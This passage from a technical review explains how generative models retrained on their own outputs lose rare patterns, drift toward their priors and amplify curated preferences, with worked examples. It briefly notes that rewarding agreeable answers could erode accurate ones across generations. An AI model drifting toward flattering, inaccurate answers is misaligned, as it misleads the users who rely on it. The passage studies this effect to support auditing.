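- *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, for instance from a tendency of the optimisation method to prefer some solutions over others.

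A larger dataset reduces only the first. The other two can add to the calibration error if they push every generation in the same direction. Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish *early* collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the distribution, from *late* collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Minority patterns are at risk in the early stage, when average quality may still look good.

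The main language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The model read each block of 64 tokens from the original data and generated the next 64, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. Without any original data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. Their output therefore narrowed and also accumulated errors.

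This experiment is weaker evidence for random loss than its fame suggests. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which favours likely outputs and had already caused problems in Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 loops. That choice probably caused part of the narrowing. The experiment also measured perplexity and did not track any demographic or political statistic.

### Three loops and the cost of choosing for quality

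*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of supplying data to image generators. Each generation's model was trained from scratch.

| Loop | Data for each new model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Model outputs only | Quality or diversity falls |
| Synthetic augmentation | Model outputs and a fixed set of real images | The same decline, more slowly |
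| Fresh data | Model outputs and new real images | No continuing decline if there are enough new images |

In the fresh-data loop, the long-run result did not depend on the first model. A simple statistical model that received 100 real and 900 synthetic examples per generation ended up equally far from the real data whether its first version had learned from 100 real examples or 1,000. This is encouraging for bias because it suggests that fresh human data can eventually remove the effect of a quirk in the first model, at least when each generation starts from new weights.

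Most people who publish generated images choose the good ones, and most image generators have a setting that does something similar automatically. Alemohammad and colleagues call this *sampling bias*. For a bell curve, they model it by multiplying the variance by a factor λ before drawing examples. With λ at 0.8, the expected variance after ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or 11% of the original, even with unlimited examples. More data slows random loss but not the loss caused by sampling bias.

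The experiments with real image generators followed the same pattern. Quality and diversity both fell without sampling bias, while adding it improved quality but made diversity fall faster. By the tenth generation, a generator of handwritten digits with λ at 0.8 produced realistic digits, but they clustered around a single version of each. A measure of image quality would not have revealed the loss of unusual handwriting. Stronger sampling bias also reduced how much synthetic data a fresh-data loop could include before performance suffered.

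### When a mixed loop returns to its starting point

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that a loop can be stable if it keeps enough real data and begins with a good enough model. Their loop reuses the original human dataset at every generation and continues training from the previous weights. Let *r* be the number of model examples per human example, so that α = 1/(1 + r). The proof also needs three properties of the model and the data:

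- ε, the distance between the human data and the best model that the architecture can express;
- c, how sharply the fit worsens when the weights move away from that best model;
- L, how much this sharpness varies from one example to another.

These combine into one number, κ = Lε/c, which is near zero when the best model fits the data almost perfectly. Bertrand and colleagues require r(1 + κ) < 1/2, so human data must make up more than two-thirds of the mix even when κ is zero.

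*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) relaxed this condition for uncurated data; its results on curated data belong to the discussion of selection. Theorem 2.2 requires κ < 1 and r < 1/(2κ). If κ is 0.05, there can be up to ten model examples for each human one, so just over 9% human data is enough. More than half the data must be human if κ is 0.5. Under these conditions, a model that starts close enough to the best one returns to it exponentially fast. With κ at 0.05 and α at 0.2, its distance from the best model shrinks by about an eighth per generation.

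These are *local* results, so they don't cover a model that starts far from the best one. They also assume unlimited data, which removes random loss. Bertrand and colleagues have a second theorem for finite samples, but it guarantees only that the model stays near the best one with high probability. The requirement that *c* be positive is awkward for large neural networks, where many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. The thresholds are therefore more useful for showing which properties help than for choosing a training mix.

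Bertrand and colleagues found that an image generator trained on half real and half synthetic faces kept about the same quality as one retrained on real faces alone. This seems to contradict Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that a fixed set of real data only delayed the decline. But in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment with faces, the pool of synthetic images grew every generation, so the real share kept falling. The two groups also define stability differently. If the distance between generated and real images rises for a few generations and then levels off, Bertrand and colleagues would call the model stable, while Alemohammad and colleagues would say it had declined.

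### Accumulation against replacement

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping all earlier data is enough to avoid model collapse without adding new human examples. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation of models wrote a new dataset of the same size. Test error rose with each generation when the new dataset replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the existing data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that served as "real" data, so the result concerns keeping the original dataset rather than keeping human writing.

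They explain the result with linear regression. Each generation fits a straight-line model to *T* examples with *d* input variables, and its predictions, plus fresh random noise of variance σ², become the next generation's data. Under replacement, the test error after *n* generations is

n · σ²d/(T − d − 1),

because every round adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error therefore stays below 1.64 times that of the first model, however long the loop runs.

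A growing dataset is not enough to limit the error if all of it is synthetic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a loop that discards the old data but generates a larger batch each time. Its error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, slowly but without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes retraining as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of each step, so larger batches slow the drift. The table gives the errors from these formulas as multiples of the first model's error.

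| Generation | Replacement | Larger synthetic batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The biography example behaves similarly. If each generation adds 100 perfectly sampled biographies to the original 100 and discards nothing, the share of women has a long-run standard deviation of only about 2.4 points. The ten original women never leave the dataset. But the share does not tend to return to 10%, because later batches move it less and less. Accumulation limits random error without correcting it, and still allows errors that consistently go in one direction. This fits the claim, discussed later with the news-text experiments, that accumulation does not stop political drift.

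Their experiment with photos of faces is the most relevant to minority patterns. Under replacement, the generated faces eventually became nearly identical. Under accumulation, test error rose much more slowly and the model still produced both men and women, but it no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. A loop can thus preserve the main divisions in the data and still lose smaller ones.

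### Later theory and its disputes

Theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that a steady supply of human data helps, but disagree on how much a training loop needs. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) analyses errors from sampling, the model's limits and optimisation together, and finds that even a constant proportion of real data significantly reduces collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists the methods for which researchers have proved that mixing in clean data helps. These include linear models, bell curves, kernel methods and simple classifiers, all far simpler than a large language model.

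*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) contrasts these results with work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model with one trained only on real data, while the stability theorems concern whether the error keeps growing over generations. A loop can settle at a fixed distance from the human data, as Gilestro's formula also predicts.

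Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that earlier bounds understated the amount of human data needed. Their criticism of the usual measure, Euclidean distance, is convincing. If one model chooses evenly among the first half of 20,000 possible outputs and another among the second half, the models have no outputs in common, yet the Euclidean distance between their probabilities is only 0.014. A theorem guaranteeing that a loop stays within 0.02 of the human data by that measure could therefore hold even if the loop replaced every output. They use the Fisher-Rao distance instead, which stays large in such cases.

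Their estimate of the human data needed is less convincing, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition and not a minimum. Applied to the biographies, with sampling at temperature 1 and no training error, it requires more than 200 human examples for every model-written one. But in the equation they analyse, any positive amount of human data would bring the share back to 10% in that case. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a loop with less human data would collapse. It does correctly suggest that guarantees are harder to obtain when there are more possible outputs and the rarest ones are rarer.

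### From a small distance to a small bias

These theorems bound test error or the distance between the model and some target distribution. None of them bounds a bias statistic directly, and whether they do so indirectly depends on which distance and which statistic are used.

For a statistic between 0 and 1, such as the share of biographies about women, the difference between two distributions can't exceed their *total variation distance*, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. That distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem. If KL is 0.02, the share can differ by at most 10 percentage points. As KL shrinks to zero, so does the largest possible bias relative to the best model. But the best model may itself differ from the human data, and if it exaggerates a stereotype, the loop will return to that exaggeration.

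The bound is much weaker for a statistic about a small group. Suppose biographies of engineers are 1% of a model's outputs. Moving 0.5% of all outputs from female to male engineers changes the total variation distance by only half a point, but it can change the share of women among engineers by 50 points. Average test error can also hide large errors on small groups. If a group supplies 1% of the test cases, its average error can be up to ten times the square root of the overall mean squared error.

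Long texts create another problem because small errors add up over many tokens. A language model whose test loss is 0.01 per token above the best possible value has a KL of about 5 over a text of 500 tokens. The formula then gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out. The flat test loss in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments therefore does not show that the political lean or the demographic balance of the stories stayed the same. To find out, researchers have to measure these properties directly at every generation.

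### Keeping human data in the mix

This theory assumes that someone can tell which examples are human. The most direct way is to record each text's origin when collecting it, which is possible for licensed archives and commissioned writing but rarely for web pages, most of which lack even a publication date in their code. Developers can instead use web crawls from before ChatGPT's release, which contain little chatbot text, although C4, one such crawl, already included machine translations. Old crawls also can't supply new slang, events or minority views. Shumailov and colleagues expect data on genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable for this reason.

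Watermarks are a second way to filter out model outputs. A developer adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's outputs, and a filter looks for that pattern. This works only for models whose developers add watermarks. Alemohammad and colleagues also raise the concern that a watermark is itself a small artificial bias. If some marked outputs escape the filter and enter the next training set, the training loop could amplify the pattern along with other biases.

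Developers have to rely on detectors for unmarked text. Suppose a third of the pages in a crawl are model-written, and a filter with the error rates of the detector in Visokay and colleagues' survey catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages. Filtering would raise the human share from 67% to about 87%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but roughly one in eight of the remaining pages would still be model-written, and those would be the ones that most resemble human writing.

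The wrongly flagged 4.5% may matter more for minority patterns, because false alarms probably aren't spread evenly. Suppose a group writes 10% of human texts, and the filter removes 20% of its texts but only 3% of everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate is only 4.7%, but the group's share of the human data falls from 10% to 8.4%. The loop will then settle around 8.4%, and adding more human data from the same filter won't correct it. Detectors that treat predictable text as machine-written would probably misflag formulaic human writing most often, such as legal notices or the simple sentences of people writing in a second language.

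*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies statistical models that first select which variables to use and then fit only those. It proves that accumulating data protects such a model only if the selection step keeps the variables that matter. A dropped variable is lost before accumulation can help. A text filter that discards a dialect would have much the same effect, even if the developer kept every page that passed.

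Some methods avoid labelling whole documents. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes training so that the model ignores tokens it already predicts with high confidence, on the theory that these are more typical of machine text. The paper reports that models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. Because the method focuses training more on unexpected words, it might also help preserve rare human patterns, but delayed collapse is not evidence that a particular minority's share stayed the same.

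## The pull of the model's own prior

A model's *prior*, meaning the tendencies it has before training on the current data, pushes its outputs in the same direction in every generation, whereas chance removes patterns in no particular direction. If a batch of text leaves it unclear how often engineers are women, the model's outputs will reflect its prior, and the next model will train on those outputs.

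Researchers studying how human language evolved worked out the theory of this process well before anyone trained chatbots on their own text. In *iterated learning*, a learner sees some examples, infers a rule that could have produced them, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. The researchers wanted to know why all human languages share certain features. One possible answer is that languages gradually take on whatever features their learners find easiest.

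### Learners who sample and learners who choose

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each rule h. After seeing data d, it computes the posterior probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d),

where P(d | h) is the probability that rule h would produce these data, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all rules, weighted by the prior. The learner then has to settle on one rule. A *sampler* picks each rule with its posterior probability, while a *chooser* always takes the rule with the highest posterior. This is a different choice from the one a tagger makes between sampling a label and picking the likeliest, because a chooser can settle on one rule and still sample varied outputs from it.

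Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a chain of samplers, the probability that a learner holds a given rule converges to that rule's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. If one learner holds each rule with its prior probability, it produces data d with probability P(d), so the next learner holds rule h with probability Σ P(h | d) · P(d), which equals P(h). The chain therefore stays at the prior once it reaches it. It reaches the prior from any starting point as long as learners can eventually move from any rule to any other. This condition fails if learners make no errors and no two rules ever fit the same data, because every later learner then keeps the first learner's rule.

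Choosers are harder to analyse. Griffiths and Kalish found that they tend to cluster around the rule with the highest prior probability, though how widely they spread depends on the rules and on how much data each learner sees. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, showed that transmission can turn a slight preference in each learner into a near-universal feature of the language.

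### Two rules and a single sentence

Suppose rule A is to call an engineer of unknown gender "he" and rule B is to use "they". Each learner follows its rule in 80% of sentences, and each new learner sees one sentence from the previous learner.

With a prior of 0.85 for rule A, a learner gives A a posterior probability of 96% after seeing "he" and 59% after seeing "they". Because A is more probable either way, a chooser always adopts it, and the chain is 100% A from the first learner onward. Samplers sometimes adopt B, and their chain settles at 85% A.

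With a prior of 0.60, a sentence with "they" lowers the probability of A to 27%, so a chooser adopts whichever rule matches the sentence. One chooser in five adopts a different rule from the previous learner, equally often in both directions. In the long run half of the choosers hold each rule, so the prior has no effect on the split, whereas with a prior of 0.85 they all end up holding A. Samplers with a prior of 0.60 settle at 60% A. If the first sampler holds B, the probability of A for the next three is 39%, 53% and 57%.

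The result for choosers also depends on how many sentences each learner sees. The table shows the long-run share of rule A.

| Sentences per learner | Choosers, prior 0.60 | Choosers, prior 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% |

Samplers stay at 60% and 85% in every row. With two sentences, choosers end up at 90% under either prior, because a "he" and a "they" cancel out and the prior breaks the tie. A prior of 0.51 would break it just as reliably. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes more generally that the strength of a learner's bias may be unrelated to how strongly it affects the language. In a self-consuming loop, a strong stereotype in the tenth generation is therefore not evidence of a strong stereotype in the first model's prior.

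### How much data the prior can outweigh

Language models usually learn proportions instead of picking one of two rules. As an illustration, treat the prior as *w* imaginary examples in which the share of women is μ, and let each generation add *N* real examples with share x. A learner that averages over all of them, as a Bayesian with a suitable prior would, produces an expected share of

(wμ + Nx) / (w + N).

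If w is 10 and N is 1,000, each generation moves 1% of the way to the prior, and covering half the distance takes about 70 generations. With 100 examples it takes about seven.

Human data stop this movement before it reaches the prior. If a fraction α of the N examples comes from people, whose share of women is h, the loop settles at

(wμ + αNh) / (w + αN).

Suppose 10% of the biographies people write are about women, and the model's prior is 2%. With 20 human examples per generation, the loop settles at 7.3%, and with 200 it settles at 9.6%. As with random loss, the number of human examples matters, but here it matters relative to the weight of the prior.

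The calibration error therefore changes sign at the prior, which would explain why the gender bias in Gemma-2-2b-it's text approached a common level. The same pull toward the prior would make an implanted trait fade over repeated fresh starts. The experiments on personality traits provide evidence about this prediction.

Longer training can resist the prior, as can more human data. Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that making each training session slightly longer than the last can preserve what the first learner taught.

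### Language models as Bayesian learners

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this theory to language models. A rule becomes any tendency that links prompts to outputs, such as conciseness or the use of rhyme, and the prior is the probability the model gives each tendency after reading its instructions but before seeing examples. Each generation has three phases:

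- *imitation*, in which the model learns from its predecessor's outputs;
- *interaction*, in which a task or a filter rules out some tendencies;
- *transmission*, in which the model takes the most probable remaining tendency and generates data from it.

Their main theorem is that after enough generations, the model puts nearly all its probability on a single tendency, one with the highest prior probability among those the filter allows.

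The guarantee depends on the transmission phase, which makes the models choosers. Samplers with a prior of 0.60 would level off at 60%. Even for choosers, the theorem can't hold at every sample size, since those with a prior of 0.60 that see only one sentence end up evenly split. Ren and colleagues assume that each learner sees enough examples to represent its predecessor accurately, but they acknowledge that too many examples slow the drift. More examples give the data more weight against the prior, which keeps each learner closer to the previous one. The theorem therefore gives the direction of change but not its speed, and it gives little assurance for small samples.

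However long the loop runs, it ends at a peak of the prior, so any growth is limited. Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline. If 90% of human sentences use "he" and the model's prior for "he" is 60%, a chain of samplers weakens the bias.

A filter changes which endpoint is possible, but it can't remove a bias it doesn't test for. Ren and colleagues had models infer which objects switch on a light, passing information between generations through prompts without changing the weights. They planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the evidence was weak, five of six versions of the prompt led to near-certainty that the screen was "off". They then added a filter that checked each inferred rule against eight original examples, but the planted rule fitted all eight and so passed. For the newer of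 two GPT-3.5 versions, the filter raised the average number of examples the final rule explained from 5.6 to 7.4, but it also raised the share of runs that ended with "screen off" from 80% to 100%.

In a second experiment, models invented acronyms, and their prior favoured acronyms that were common words. When 4 to 10 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, the final share of common words was above 92%. When only 2 were, the final share was 44%. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms kept the final share between 22% and 50%. Ren and colleagues say this filter pushed the share below its starting level, but in their results this happened for only one of the five starting mixes.

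### Response length under repeated preference training

To test a loop that changes the model's weights, Ren and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on a dataset of human conversations. In each round, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the top- and bottom-ranked responses formed the pair for DPO. The model's responses became much longer on average than those of a model trained only by imitation or one trained with RLHF. Their length kept rising, as did the rate at which GPT-4 preferred them to the imitation-only model's responses.

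They then told the judge that it preferred concise answers. Responses lengthened more slowly and stayed about as helpful, but a stronger demand for brevity made them much less helpful.

This is good evidence that a judge's instructions can steer a loop, but weaker evidence for the pull of a prior. If the judge favoured long answers, selection would explain the growth even if the model had no tendency toward length. A control that picked winners at random would have separated the two explanations. Selection can also push answers past the lengths common in the initial model's outputs, which a return to the prior can't do.

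### Fine-tuning and Bayesian updating

Ren and colleagues concede that training does not strictly follow Bayes' rule, partly because developers usually stop before the model has fully learned the data. But they argue that every training method makes its examples more probable, as Bayesian updating does. This argument supports the direction of the effect but not its size. For example, stopping early leaves a model closer to its initial weights, as if the prior were stronger.

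Networks that do not explicitly compute posteriors can still magnify a bias. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which simple neural networks, ten per generation, passed on the meanings of *quantifiers*, words such as "most" and "few", for 300 generations. The meanings started out random and ended up mostly monotone, like that of "at least three", which stays true when the number grows. An earlier experiment had shown that single networks learn such meanings more easily.

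The prior of a pretrained language model is hard to define. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a rule, such as data from other tasks and the learning algorithm. For a model being fine-tuned, that covers its pre-training, its instructions and the training procedure. Ren and colleagues were able to change the prior with one sentence in a prompt, so the weights alone do not determine it. A network that starts pre-training from random weights has not yet learned any associations about people, such as stereotypes of engineers, and its prior probably depends more on how simple a pattern is than on its content. The theory therefore predicts a stronger pull toward a model's existing stereotypes in repeated fine-tuning than in repeated pre-training.

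The theorems also assume that every generation starts with the same prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites work showing that when learners with different biases share a chain, the stronger biases dominate. Ren and colleagues alternated GPT-3.5 with Claude 3 and report that their main findings held, although the two models may have similar priors.

Continued training breaks the assumption more seriously, because each model's posterior becomes the next one's prior and nothing pulls the loop back to the original model. In the two-rule example, suppose a learner gives rule A a probability of 60%, writes sentences in proportion to its current beliefs, and updates on them without ever starting afresh. Its belief in A stays at 60% on average over many runs, but in each run it drifts until the learner is almost certain of one rule. That rule is A in 60% of runs, or in 80% if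 the learner writes only from whichever rule it currently favours. Carrying over the weights can thus turn a moderate belief into near-certainty, even in a loop that would have settled at the prior if each model had started afresh.

### A test over ten generations

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the account by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. Each generation's model wrote 50,000 passages, which were used to train the next. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment fits the assumption of a shared prior but doesn't address continued training.

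Among 200 English verbs, half regular and half irregular, the share of regular forms rose steadily from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular forms such as "wrung" gave way to regular ones such as "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. For Llama-2, a measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31.

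Guo and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues' theorem predicts steady growth of a bias, not this rise and fall. But the two results are compatible, because a chain can move closer to its prior in every generation while a particular statistic rises and then falls, as long as there are more than two rules.

The best evidence for a prior comes from a second starting dataset, which Guo and colleagues made artificially regular. Its score fell from 0.52 to 0.33, close to the final score of 0.31 for ordinary text. They modelled this comparison on an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from earlier participants' answers. Within four generations, participants settled on a rising straight line regardless of what the first ones had seen. In the language models, though, general degradation could also have brought both scores down to a similar level. Scoring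 the pretrained model's text before any fine-tuning would show whether it is also near 0.3.

Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling, which complicates the result further because both favour likely outputs in every generation. The rise and fall also appeared at a temperature of 1, though later, so the lower temperature can't be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that it is still unknown when fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior. They did not measure social bias.

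In another condition, Guo and colleagues had a larger model score how well each passage conveyed its content, and they trained only on the top 70%. The structure score ended at 0.48, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. Regular verb forms still rose to 71%. That fits the role Ren and colleagues give to filtering, since "wringed" conveys the meaning about as well as "wrung" and a filter for content is unlikely to reject it.

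## Selection by users and filters

When people keep some outputs and discard others, imitation training starts to work like preference training. Each new model copies only the outputs that people kept, which already lean toward what people like, and this bias grows with every generation.

JourneyDB is a dataset of images that users of the image generator Midjourney selected. Midjourney offers four images for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like best. Only these enlarged images enter the dataset. Ferbach and colleagues based their theory of curated data on this process.

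### Choosing one output from several

In each generation, the model draws K outputs independently and a user keeps one of them. The probability of keeping output x_k is

e^(r(x_k)) / Σ e^(r(x_j)),

where the sum runs over all K outputs and the *reward* r is a number for how much users like an output. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO also uses. Only differences in reward matter. If one picture has a reward 0.5 higher than another, a user prefers it at odds of e^0.5 to 1, or about 1.65 to 1, and so keeps it in 62% of direct comparisons. Among three ordinary rivals it wins 35% of the time instead of 25%.

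The next model trains only on the kept outputs. The theory assumes that it learns their distribution exactly and from unlimited data, which leaves out copying errors and random loss. Its probability for an output x is then

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 other outputs of the current model. An output that wins more often than one time in K gains probability, and one that wins less often loses it.

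As K grows, the sum in the choice rule approaches K times the model's average of e^r, by the law of large numbers, so H(x) approaches e^(r(x)) / E[e^r]. Since the denominator is the same for every output, each generation multiplies an output's weight by e^(r(x)) and then rescales the weights to sum to one. After t generations, the weight is proportional to p(0)(x) · e^(t·r(x)).

RLHF leads to the same formula. Its usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the initial model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective weights each output x by p(0)(x) · e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of curation match RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1 and a hundred rounds to 0.01. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, because curation involves no reward model and the new model is never trained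 on rejected outputs. Developers using RLHF also choose β deliberately, whereas repeated curation lowers the effective β every generation without anyone deciding to lower it.

Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures have soft lighting, and users give these pictures a reward 0.5 higher than the rest. If users choose among many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of soft lighting by 1.65. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about nine rounds. With only two candidates, the change is much slower.

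| Generations | Soft-lit share, many candidates | Soft-lit share, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 48% |

A kind of output that is preferred in only 62% of direct comparisons can eventually make up nearly all of the output. The number of candidates, K, mostly affects how long this takes. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation, because H(x) can never exceed K.

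### Why variety in reward disappears

Selection can raise the average reward only while outputs differ in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in each generation the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. In the soft-lighting example with many candidates, the average rises by only 0.004 in the first round, when nearly all pictures are alike. It rises by about 0.08 in a round that starts from an even split, where the variance is greatest.

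Because the average can't exceed e^(r*), its increases have a finite sum. The variance must therefore shrink to zero, and the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward. Those outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another. If users like portraits of old and young people equally, and more than any other picture, a model that starts with three portraits of young people for every one of an old person will end with the same ratio. This convergence result requires the initial model to give the highest-reward outputs some probability, since users can't choose pictures the model never produces.

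### Mixing in reference data

Reference data, from people or from the initial model, can stop this takeover. Let λ be the ratio of curated outputs to reference data in each training set. If λ is below 1/(K − 1) and the loop starts at the reference distribution, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The curated share of the training set is λ/(1 + λ), so the condition requires this share to be below 1/K. The limit is half for a choice between two outputs and a quarter for a choice among Midjourney's four pictures.

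The proof works because one round of selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K. Suppose that no output is more than M times as probable in the current model as in the reference data. In the next generation, this ratio is at most (1 + λKM)/(1 + λ). That bound is no larger than M if M = 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), so the ratio never exceeds this value. With four candidates and 20% curated data, M is 4, so soft-lit pictures that start at 1% can never exceed 4%. This limit on each output is more useful for tracking a bias than the divergence, which can stay small while a rare group's share multiplies.

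Under the conditions described earlier, human data bring an uncurated loop back to the best model, but a curated loop settles at a compromise. Ferbach and colleagues show that even if the curated loop starts exactly at the human data distribution, its average of e^r rises and stays above the starting level, as long as the human data contain outputs with different rewards.

They did not prove that the mixed loop converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved this for some cases. When the curated share c is below 1/K, the loop approaches the same endpoint from any starting model, and its distance from that endpoint is multiplied by at most Kc each generation. With two candidates (K = 2) and 40% curated data, the factor is 0.8. For larger curated shares, convergence is still an open question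 when K is finite. But in the limit of infinite K, where curation is strongest, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for any positive share of reference data, provided that the reference includes some top-rewarded outputs. The 1/K condition becomes stricter as K grows but is not needed in the limit, so it probably reflects the method of proof more than a real threshold.

When 1% of the reference pictures have soft lighting, their formula for that limit gives the long-run share of soft-lit pictures in the example.

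| Reference share of training data | Soft-lit pictures in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 3% |

The sharp change between 20% and 40% reference data resembles the threshold for multiplicative copying errors. While soft-lit pictures are rare, selection multiplies their share by 1.65 and dilution multiplies it by the curated share of the data. If the product exceeds 1, which happens with less than about 39% reference data, the pictures spread until they are common enough for their growth to slow. Cutting the reference share from 50% to 40% would therefore change little, but cutting it from 40% to 30% could greatly amplify the preference.

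Reference data also protect the loop against small errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in reward can produce an endpoint that shares no outputs with the old one, provided that some outputs have rewards close enough to the maximum. The change can be slow, however. If two phrasings start out equally common and one has a reward advantage of 0.001, it needs about 2,200 generations to reach 90%, even with many candidates. The result is therefore relevant to larger errors and longer loops, but hardly applies to ten rounds of fine-tuning.

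### Aeroplanes and confident classifiers

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos divided equally among ten classes. In each generation, the model produced 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 of them for further training. An image classifier with 92% accuracy took the place of human users.

In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed from ten classes to aeroplanes. This isn't surprising, since a clear picture of an aeroplane would be chosen over a clear picture of a dog at odds of about 148 to 1, a much stronger preference than people usually have.

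The second experiment is more informative about bias. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely, so no class received a bonus by name. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar results. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mainly to the unequal classes. But *precision*, a measure of how realistic individual images are, improved.

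Adding real data prevented most of this imbalance. With λ = 1/2, which made two-thirds of each training set real, the class proportions stayed roughly equal. Average reward rose at first and then levelled off. The theorem doesn't necessarily explain this stability, because λ = 1/2 satisfies its condition only when users choose between two images. Selection kept one image in 20. If each was the winner from a group of 20, the theorem would require a curated share below 5%, and the experiment would show that much more curated data can be safe in practice than the theorem guarantees.

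### Bias or alignment

The mathematics is the same whether selection favours helpful answers or a stereotype. People who want a model to follow users' preferences would call the result alignment, but someone whose preferences had no influence could reasonably call it bias. Which term fits depends partly on who selects. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings of generated images. According to its documentation, most of the raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Developers used these ratings to train a reward model, which selected images for the widely used LAION-Aesthetics datasets. The tastes of a small group can therefore influence models whose users never rated the images.

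Users with no preference about gender can still change the gender balance by selecting for a trait that correlates with it. Suppose women appear in 80% of soft-lit pictures and 50% of the others, and in about 50% of all pictures at the start. If users select for soft lighting from many candidates, women appear in 68% of pictures after ten rounds, and the share approaches 80% in the long run. Auditors could find the cause by measuring gender separately within soft-lit and other pictures, but not by asking users about their attitudes to gender.

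Selecting text for one trait could also change other traits correlated with it. Raters who prefer polished prose may reduce the share of outputs written in a dialect, and users who reward agreeable answers may reduce the share of accurate ones. These side effects could grow with each generation even as the selected trait improves. Measuring satisfaction alone would not reveal them, so a developer has to compare the kept and rejected outputs on other traits before training on the kept ones.

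### Groups with different preferences

Disagreement among users can preserve variety, but only if each user's taste stays the same across all the candidates. Zhao and colleagues allow raters to differ, but treat their differences as independent noise on each candidate. This noise averages out into a single effective reward, so the training loop still collapses without reference data.

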